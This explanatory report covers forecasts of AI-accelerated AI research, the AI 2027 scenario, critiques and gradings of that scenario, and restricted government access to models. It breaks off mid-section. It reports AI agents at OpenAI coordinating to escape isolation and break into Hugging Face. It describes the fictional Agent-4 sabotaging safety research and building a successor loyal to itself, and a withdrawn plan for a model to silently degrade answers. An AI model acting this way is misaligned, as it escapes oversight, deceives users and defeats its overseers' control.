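# Forecasts of AI-accelerated AI research and restricted government access to dangerous models

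## What these forecasts predict and how they are made

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to develop the next ones. Some forecasters expect that within a few years, AI systems will do so much of the research that AI progresses several times faster than it would with human researchers alone. Many also expect that only a small group will have access to the most capable models, because the developers, or governments with authority over them, will restrict them.

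People often make the two predictions together because the skills overlap. A model that can write and run research code for hours without help can also search a computer network for weaknesses. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, the training that teaches a fictional model to code also makes it a good hacker, and its knowledge could help terrorists design biological weapons. Events have since borne out the hacking prediction. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that roughly 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence on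 weapons is weaker. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons, which falls short of showing that the models could provide such help.

Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a model that speeds up research does so for whoever holds it. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence in the report that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers go faster. Outsiders who forecast the speed of research therefore work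 without some of the best data.

The two predictions still need separate tests. Measurements of tasks, code and computation help estimate how fast AI research can go, but access to dangerous models depends on what companies and governments decide. The AI Futures Project made this distinction in 2026, when it said that its dates assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

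### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

The present-day version can start with much weaker machines. A researcher has an idea, such as a change in how a model learns from its mistakes. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, writes the code, runs a small-scale experiment and reports the result. The researcher builds the changes that work into the next model. The company immediately uses that model for its own research, often before any customer gets it. The new model can take on tasks that the old one failed at, so each round begins with more and better labour than the last.

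The supply of such labour could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. An agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. OpenAI's capacity is therefore equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the token count is uncertain. This estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than a present one, and that all of OpenAI's computing power goes to research, although the company needs much of it for customers.

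Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone, without more or better chips. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its research almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Several things could slow this acceleration: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of the staff's ability.

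Salvaggio doubts that the loop closes at all. He argues that recent gains come largely from training on problems that a computer can grade, such as code and mathematics, and need not carry over to deciding what to study. He cites an experiment in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished conference papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had obviously failed. By contrast, the AI Futures Project reports preliminary results in which P-Zero Research found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a par with human experts in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. However, P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, and Salvaggio's doubts do not concern such tasks. The loop can also begin without full automation. While people still choose the experiments, AI can speed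 up the rest of the work, though the gain is limited by how fast those people can choose well.

### Measures and milestones

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. If a team finishes work in one week that would take two weeks without AI, its uplift is 2x. Research speedup is how many times faster AI progress is because researchers use AI. At a speedup of 1.5x, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

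Research usually speeds up less than coding does, and a worked example by Thomas Kwa of METR shows why. Kwa (2026) supposes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that code output has since risen eightfold. Under a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83. Research also depends on computing power, which AI help with coding does not increase. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 2.83 to the power 0.55, or about 1.77. The result depends heavily on the share of time that coding took before AI. Kwa's figure of half is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. A share of 30 per cent would give a research speedup of about 1.4, and a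 share of 70 per cent about 2.2.

Definitions of research speedup also differ in scope, so published speedups can be compared only after checking what each one measures. *AI 2027* counts only better algorithms, which it takes to be about half of AI progress, so a speedup of 1.5 makes overall progress only about 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for overall progress in capabilities. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause.

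Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, which puts hardware and software progress on one scale. If a company trains a model with ten times the computation of its predecessor, using a new method that reaches any given level of ability with half the computation, the new model has twenty times the effective compute. This calculation requires a way to tell when two models are equally able. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of ability, instead of effective compute.

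An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by the time a skilled person needs. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. It then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person. It does not cover all office work, because METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity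 and have clear criteria of success. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

Forecasters attach their dates to three milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Managers with 2,000 engineers, forced to choose, would keep the AI |
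| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | One system matches a leading tax lawyer at tax law and a leading virologist at virology |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | If a typical professional scores 100 and the best person 200, the AI scores 400 |

The scores in the last row follow the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. An Automated Coder may still be poor at choosing experiments, so the next milestone could come years later. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, loosely for something near Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

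### Three ways to forecast

A written scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of events. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote what it thought most likely on the most important points, then filled in details it knew were each improbable. Detail makes a scenario easy to check afterwards and exposes gaps in the reasoning, but it also makes the whole story unlikely. Ten independent details, each 80 per cent probable, have only about an 11 per cent chance of all coming true. One remedy is to write several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five from two variables, one of which was whether automated research drives rapid growth in capability.

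Other forecasters fit a mathematical model to past measurements and run it forward. Chan and colleagues use the simplest version. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three since 2024. If the faster pace holds, AI will complete tasks of several months by mid-2028. The forecast depends heavily on which past period the forecaster extends. Starting from eight hours, two years of growth gives a horizon of about 2,000 hours (a working year) if it doubles every three months, but about 86 hours (two working weeks) if it doubles every seven. More elaborate models allow for slowing growth in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. Forecasters run many simulations with different assumptions to get a range of dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the numbers in its model and that the rest are intuitive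 guesses. The method is useful because critics can change one guess and see how far the date moves.

A survey collects judgements from many people, who can weigh considerations that no model includes, but their answers are sensitive to how the questions are worded. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do any job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Surveys can also ask about consequences, as METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* did. In practice, researchers combine methods. Bengio and colleagues drew on both scenarios and forecasts for their account of the years to 2030, and scenario writers rely on fitted trends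 for their dates.

### The most likely year and the median year

A forecast of a date is really a spread of probabilities over many years, and people summarise it in two ways. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median is the date by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. In forecasts of AI milestones the mode usually comes first, because the spread is skewed to the right: the event cannot happen earlier than today, but it can be delayed by decades. Take an invented forecast from the start of 2027:

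| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 16% | 22% |
| 2029 | 13% | 35% |
| 2030 | 10% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The modal year is 2028 and the median year is 2031. This forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year while giving the milestone only a 16 per cent chance of arriving then. Real forecasts can be more lopsided. In December 2025 Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10 per cent chance by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 per cent chance only by 2085.

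Scenario writers face a related problem. If they give each of several stages its most likely duration, the total tends to be too short, because each stage can overrun by more than it can finish early.

Newspapers have confused the modal year with the median. *AI 2027* took its title from the modal year, and the AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared that year with a newer median. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median forecast for AGI of 2028 when the scenario was published and of December 2030 in January 2026. His median had moved two to three years later, but comparing 2027 with the newer median made the delay look about a year longer.

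### Degrees of restricted access

Restricted access means limiting a model to its developer, to approved organisations or to chosen governments. Most new models go through a period of the tightest restriction, when only the developer's own staff use them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Limiting a model to internal use does not interrupt the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing.

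Under government-only access, the developer also supplies the model to chosen state bodies, such as a cyber defence agency, but not to businesses or the public. Approved-partner access adds organisations that the developer or a government has vetted. For example, a firm that maintains widely used software might get the model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

In the loosest arrangement, the public gets a model with safeguards that block or weaken dangerous help, and vetted users get a version without them, for instance to write working attack code against their own networks. Developers can apply such safeguards to AI research as well as to weapons. Anthropic at first planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective on some requests about AI development, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The programmer Simon Willison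 objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers in order to slow down other people's research, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread criticism.

How long any of these restrictions matters depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time between a leading closed model and a freely downloadable model of similar ability. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate of four months. At that lag, a closed model from January has a free equivalent in May, which anyone can run and whose safeguards users can remove. If the lag runs from the public release and the developer uses the model internally for six weeks beforehand, its researchers have a lead of about five and a half months over people who rely on free models.

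## The AI 2027 scenario and how its predictions have fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional company month by month until its AI outperforms people at every intellectual task. It gives a figure for how much each new model speeds up research and describes who is allowed to use the model. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Some of its predictions were for dates that have now passed, so they can be compared with what happened.

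### How the authors wrote it

The scenario has five authors: Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety; Romeo Dean, a computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They began work in early 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, they wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, and did this many times.

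AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong, but he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips.

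The group published several research reports alongside the story, but Lifland told AXRP that the story's dates came only partly from them. The group made its forecast of computing power early and used it directly in the story. The forecasts of dates came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise they mainly explained reasoning the group had already used.

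Lifland also described a problem with writing a scenario month by month. If a drastic event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, even though it has about a two in three chance of happening at least once over three years. The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably still included too few surprises.

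AI 2027 has two endings. In the first, which its authors considered more likely, the company races on and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the second, the company slows down for a few months and builds an AI that does what its makers want. Lifland said they added the second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a version in which humanity had a safer margin of time, but could not make the international politics believable.

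### Who may use each model in the story

The fictional company, OpenBrain, is American and is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The research speedups below count better algorithms only.

| Model | Research speedup | Who may use it | What others know or receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | 1.5x, later 2x | Staff at first, then the public | The public gets a cheaper version in late 2026 |
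| Agent-2, January 2027 | 3x | Staff | About 50 American officials know its full abilities; China steals it in February |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 4x, rising to 10x by June | Staff; from August, close allies in a limited form | The President sees an early version; the public gets a weaker one in July |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 50x | Staff | The public and foreign allies learn of it from a leak in October |

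In the scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once competitors have matched its older public model. It doesn't release Agent-2, citing the model's dangers, but mainly because it wants to use the model for research. The people who know what Agent-2 can do include about 200 people at the company, some 50 government officials (including 15 from the White House and 10 from the Department of Defense), and a number of Chinese spies. The company briefs the government because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it. The Department of Defense is most interested in Agent-2's ability to attack computer networks.

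In the scenario, Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because experiments need computing power and each additional programmer adds less than the one before. The British government is unaware of this because OpenBrain agreed to share models with the British AI safety institute only before "deployment", which the agreement defined as release outside the company. In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public, a less capable model that costs a tenth as much to run. In August, the White House gives limited access to Agent-3 to its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

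In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 enables the company to make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a staff member leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The public first hears of Agent-4 through the leak, and foreign allies discover that the Americans had been showing them obsolete models. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 from December 2027, but the public has to wait until 2028.

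In the scenario, the company makes the important decisions about access, including withholding its best models from the public. The White House tightens security around the models and controls what allies see, but the government does not help run the company until October 2027, after the leak.

### The model behind the date

The story depends on OpenBrain having a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply, which makes it a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The forecasters built two models to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

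The simpler one extends the trend in METR's time horizons, using the length of task an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. It starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumes that the first doubling takes about four and a half months. The forecaster chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, then shortens the whole period because AI will help with the research. Repeated simulations give a spread of dates.

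A second model, which the authors preferred, starts by estimating when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower target than the simpler model uses, and adds time for several remaining gaps between test problems and real work, such as handling large codebases.

The version of the time-horizon forecast on the scenario's website had a median of 2028 and a most likely year of 2027 for the arrival of superhuman coders. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, had predicted that they would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought.

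### titotal's critique

The authors invited criticism and offered to pay for it. The most detailed response came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who works as a computational physicist. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) examined the code and the written explanation, and argued that the assumed shape of one curve largely determined the forecast.

The forecasters gave a weight of about 45 per cent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The time for an endless series of such doublings adds up to a finite total:

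4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in early 2029. This sum does not depend on the starting horizon or the horizon required for a superhuman coder, so they can change when the milestone arrives within the 45 months but cannot delay it any further. The table below applies the two growth rules to different starting points and targets, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and no speedup of the research by AI.

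| Starting horizon and target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second to 10 years | 117 months | 42 months |

Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the milestone by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only about eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. A Reddit user tested the full model by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many simulations did not use the superexponential curve. The curve's shape therefore determined the most likely year, from which the scenario took its title, much more than it determined the median.

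The simulations labelled "exponential" also curved upwards, because the model always assumed that AI would speed up its own development. titotal ran this part of the calculation backwards and found it implied that AI research was going about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI assistance had sped up research by between 3 and 30 per cent.

The critique also found that parts of the published explanation did not match the code. The write-up of the preferred model described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use the result. It used dates that the forecasters entered themselves, which Lifland said the curve had "informed". A graph on the scenario's website showed a smooth line of time horizons rising towards the superhuman coder, but the forecasting model had not produced that line. Kokotajlo and Alexander later plotted the results of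 new AI models against it. Lifland checked the line against actual simulations and agreed that it was not representative.

The last objection would apply to any model of this kind. METR had 11 data points at the time. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted those points equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. By varying which points to trust and which trend to continue, titotal drew six curves, with arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to never.

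### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, a statement they later withdrew. In December 2025 they published a full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. By then they had corrected the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and had made a few small improvements of their own. With Lifland's numbers, the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent. They paid each critic $500.

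One correction, to how the code calculated the speedup from AI assistance, accounted for nine months of the delay and removed much of the mismatch with the years before 2025.

They stood by the shape of the curve, and Lifland wrote that they should have put even more weight on superexponential growth, for two main reasons. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, no limit to its time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, someone who can manage a thousand-year project, by planning it, dividing it up and noticing mistakes, needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new knowledge in every field.

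In the critique, titotal had already challenged early versions of both arguments. The blogger thought an infinite horizon made little sense because it would correspond to a task that takes a person forever. Titotal also doubted that longer tasks become progressively easier for AI to learn, because an amateur can often do a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes experience, and there are far fewer worked examples of such projects to train on.

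Lifland's first argument is sound if AI will surpass people at tasks of every length, but it does not establish when the curve turns upwards or how sharply, and the date depends on both. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 10 per cent less, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The original model fixed this reduction at 10 per cent. Lifland's revision in mid-2025 let it vary, and the group has since replaced the whole model with one that relies less on time horizons.

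The two sides also disagreed about whether a model this uncertain should influence anyone's decisions. titotal argued that it should not, because in titotal's profession a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. The blogger had seen people base life decisions on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people cannot avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work, and refusing to name a date usually amounts to assuming that it is far away. Another blogger took a middle position in *The practical value of flawed models*. This writer defended the use of imperfect models, but had found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

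A rough model is probably better than none for someone who would otherwise rely on intuition, but that is a weaker defence of how this model was presented. Readers saw a precise-looking graph that the model had not produced, and a median that later moved by more than two years after bug fixes and modest improvements.

### The title

When the team began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median year for AI that could do all human work was 2027. By publication, it had moved to 2028. His co-authors' medians were later still, though Lifland told AXRP that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as at least close to the most likely year. They kept the 2027 date partly because changing it would have taken work.

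AI 2027 included a footnote saying that its authors' median dates were somewhat later than the story's. Many readers missed it, so in November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a clarifying note near the top of the website.

The choice of year also makes the scenario harder to grade. Each author thought it more likely than not that events would take longer than in the story, so AI progress that falls somewhat behind the story may still be on time by their own forecasts. Critics can fairly say that this gives the authors two ways to be right, because they can point to the story if progress is fast and to their median forecasts if it is slower. Testing the story against events, and the medians against the date the milestone arrives, would prevent this.

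### Grading the predictions

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early check by a reader, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described progress as about one month behind. The scenario was only six months old, so a one-month delay would mean that five months of predicted events took six, or about 83 per cent of the predicted pace.

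The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75 per cent, developments that take twelve months in the scenario take sixteen in reality.

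They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the chapter on mid-2026 had done worse.

| Prediction for mid-2026 | The authors' assessment in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones | About right |
| China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI | Still a reasonable estimate, though they had little data |
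| China starts to merge its companies' AI research into one national programme | No sign of it |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Probably not achieved |
| Public concern about AI grows | The largest error: the survey they had chosen showed no rise |

Chinese models lagged by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the authors suspected that the real gap was larger. A four-month lag would have meant that a Chinese model as capable as April's Claude Mythos Preview existed by August, and they did not believe one did.

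They admitted that they were not experts on China's national programme, but they thought they would have heard of a merger on that scale. In the story, the merger begins in mid-2026 and gives China's leading company almost half of the country's computing power for AI. This missed prediction affects later chapters, since OpenBrain's managers and the White House repeatedly justify going faster by pointing to a unified Chinese rival close behind.

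The prediction about security uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which the third of five levels means protection against the most capable criminal groups and against insiders. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, because neither company could yet secure its systems against its own AI agents. They added that the companies might do better if the test covered only model theft.

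### Can authors grade themselves?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have an interest in the result, because their reputations depend partly on it and Kokotajlo uses the measured pace as evidence for his current forecasts. But they published numerical predictions in advance, so anyone can repeat the comparison, and they reported their failures. Their February figure was also less flattering than the one-month delay the outside reader described.

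They still had to make many choices. For the August grading, they dropped predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power because these were old, and left out the computing budget of China's leading company because they had too little data. They kept the survey of public concern but wondered whether another measure would have been better, since people seemed to them to be talking about AI much more than a year before. A reader objected that they were judging by the people around them, who are unusually interested in AI. One author agreed that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions, and suggested that public concern might not belong in a calculation about the speed of technical progress. That is a reasonable point, but leaving public concern out would have raised the score.

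Coding uplift, one of the most important measures, is an estimate. For 2026, the available figures ranged from 1.04x, at the low end of a METR study, to 4x in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo settled on 2x. A grader who used either extreme would reach a very different conclusion about the scenario.

This kind of uncertainty can also lower the scenario's grade. After AI 2027 came out, METR released a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project responded by lowering its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025. Measured against the levels in the scenario, AI's help had therefore barely increased in a year, although the project believed it had risen significantly. The project said this arguably made the grade too harsh.

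Little independent grading has been done, though it would remove some of these doubts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares many people's survey predictions, made before the results were known, which gives a useful standard for judging any single forecaster. But the AI Futures Project helped write that analysis too.

So far, even an impartial grader could test only the part of the scenario that was easier to predict. The AI 2027 team wrote in 2025 that its forecast up to the end of 2026 had much firmer support than the rest, because it mostly extended existing trends. The large research speedups and the decisions to withhold Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 begin in 2027. The team calculated in August that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent. Both dates assume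 that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same reduced pace as the months already past. If AI speeds up research less than the team expects, events will fall further behind the scenario during 2027.

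## Two models that turn measurements into dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting models behind *AI 2027* with a single larger one, the AI Futures Model. It starts from measurements of current AI systems and simulates research until a superintelligence exists. Two months later Thomas Kwa of METR published a competing model with 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33. Kwa objected mainly that the larger model relied too heavily on METR's own measure, the time horizon. The AI Futures Project has since added other measures, and its forecast dates have moved earlier three times.

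### From automated coding to superintelligence

The first stage of the AI Futures Model covers the automation of coding. Each simulation has a company with human programmers, AI agents and a supply of computing power. As effective compute grows, agents do more of the coding, which leads to better algorithms that raise effective compute further. The stage ends when the company has an Automated Coder.

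The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecasters' curve levels off at 105 per cent, so it passes full automation. If it levelled off at exactly 100 per cent, people would always keep a few tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. Those last few tasks would limit how fast the whole job could be done. If AI does 95 per cent of a job instantly and people do the other 5 per cent at their old speed, the job takes a twentieth of the original time, and no further improvement to the automated part can shorten it. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The AI Futures Model softens this limit slightly by letting a company make up for a shortage of one kind of coding with more of another.

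The next factor is research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think the best researchers get about four times as much progress out of the same experiments as a median researcher. They assume AI's taste improves by a fixed amount for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Kokotajlo estimates this amount at 3 standard deviations of human ability, and Lifland at 2.3. About one researcher in a thousand is at least three standard deviations above the average. By Kokotajlo's estimate, an AI with average taste would reach that level after one year of progress at the 2025 pace, or after about ten weeks if research were going five times as fast. By Lifland's, it would take about 30 per cent longer.

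This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

In the last stage, AI improves itself without needing people. Better taste leads to better algorithms, which produce AI with still better taste, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. The returns to software research, meaning how much efficiency a given amount of extra research adds, determine which effect is stronger. If taste improves fast enough, the simulated company soon has a superintelligence. Otherwise, progress depends more on getting additional chips.

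### Dates from time horizons

The first version of the model used time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its inputs were much the same as those of the *AI 2027* time-horizon model, but the new model calculated the effective compute needed to reach the required time horizon and simulated progress until a company had that much.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was 2032. The launch post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

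By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had revised its test suite, which made the trend steeper, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the pace. Both forecasters had used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

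The forecasters disagreed about the requirement even more than this change suggests. In the December version, Lifland set it at about 125 years of human work. Going from one year to 125 requires seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at his pace of 4.5 months per doubling.

The current horizon is also uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the available tasks. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at Kokotajlo's pace. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks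 whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Horizons are two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, which matter more for an Automated Coder.

It is also unclear how long the fast trend can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Its author suspected that much of this speed came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Companies could expand this quickly while it used little of their computing power, but would have to slow down once it used a large share. The author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

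### How much the curve's shape matters

Using time horizons also revived the dispute over "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling comes more easily than the last. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter controls how much more effective compute each doubling needs compared with the one before. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo defended superexponential growth with a simple picture in which the quality of work rises with the time spent on it.

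Suppose a person starts a task with a score of 0 and gains 10 points an hour. An AI starts at 40, because it already knows a lot, but gains only 5 points an hour. The person catches up after eight hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If training raises the AI's rate to 7.5 points an hour, the horizon doubles to 16 hours. Raising the rate to 8.75 doubles it again to 32 hours, with half as much improvement as the first doubling took. If the AI also gains 10 points an hour, the person never catches up, so the horizon is infinite.

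A physicist replied that no person or machine keeps improving its work at a steady rate, and that returns to extra time eventually diminish. The physicist added that chess programs are far better than any grandmaster but still cannot solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were too simple but said that curved ones led to the same conclusion. He also said that a steady exponential trend was reasonable if combined with a lower requirement for the Automated Coder.

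The picture shows how a horizon could grow faster than exponentially, but not when that faster growth would begin. Kwa found that changing this one parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The range is so wide partly because, in the AI Futures Model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so any doublings still to come by then take longer.

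### METR's simpler model

Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026. It leaves out time horizons and does not separate research taste from coding. Two equations describe how research improves software and how better AI automates research:

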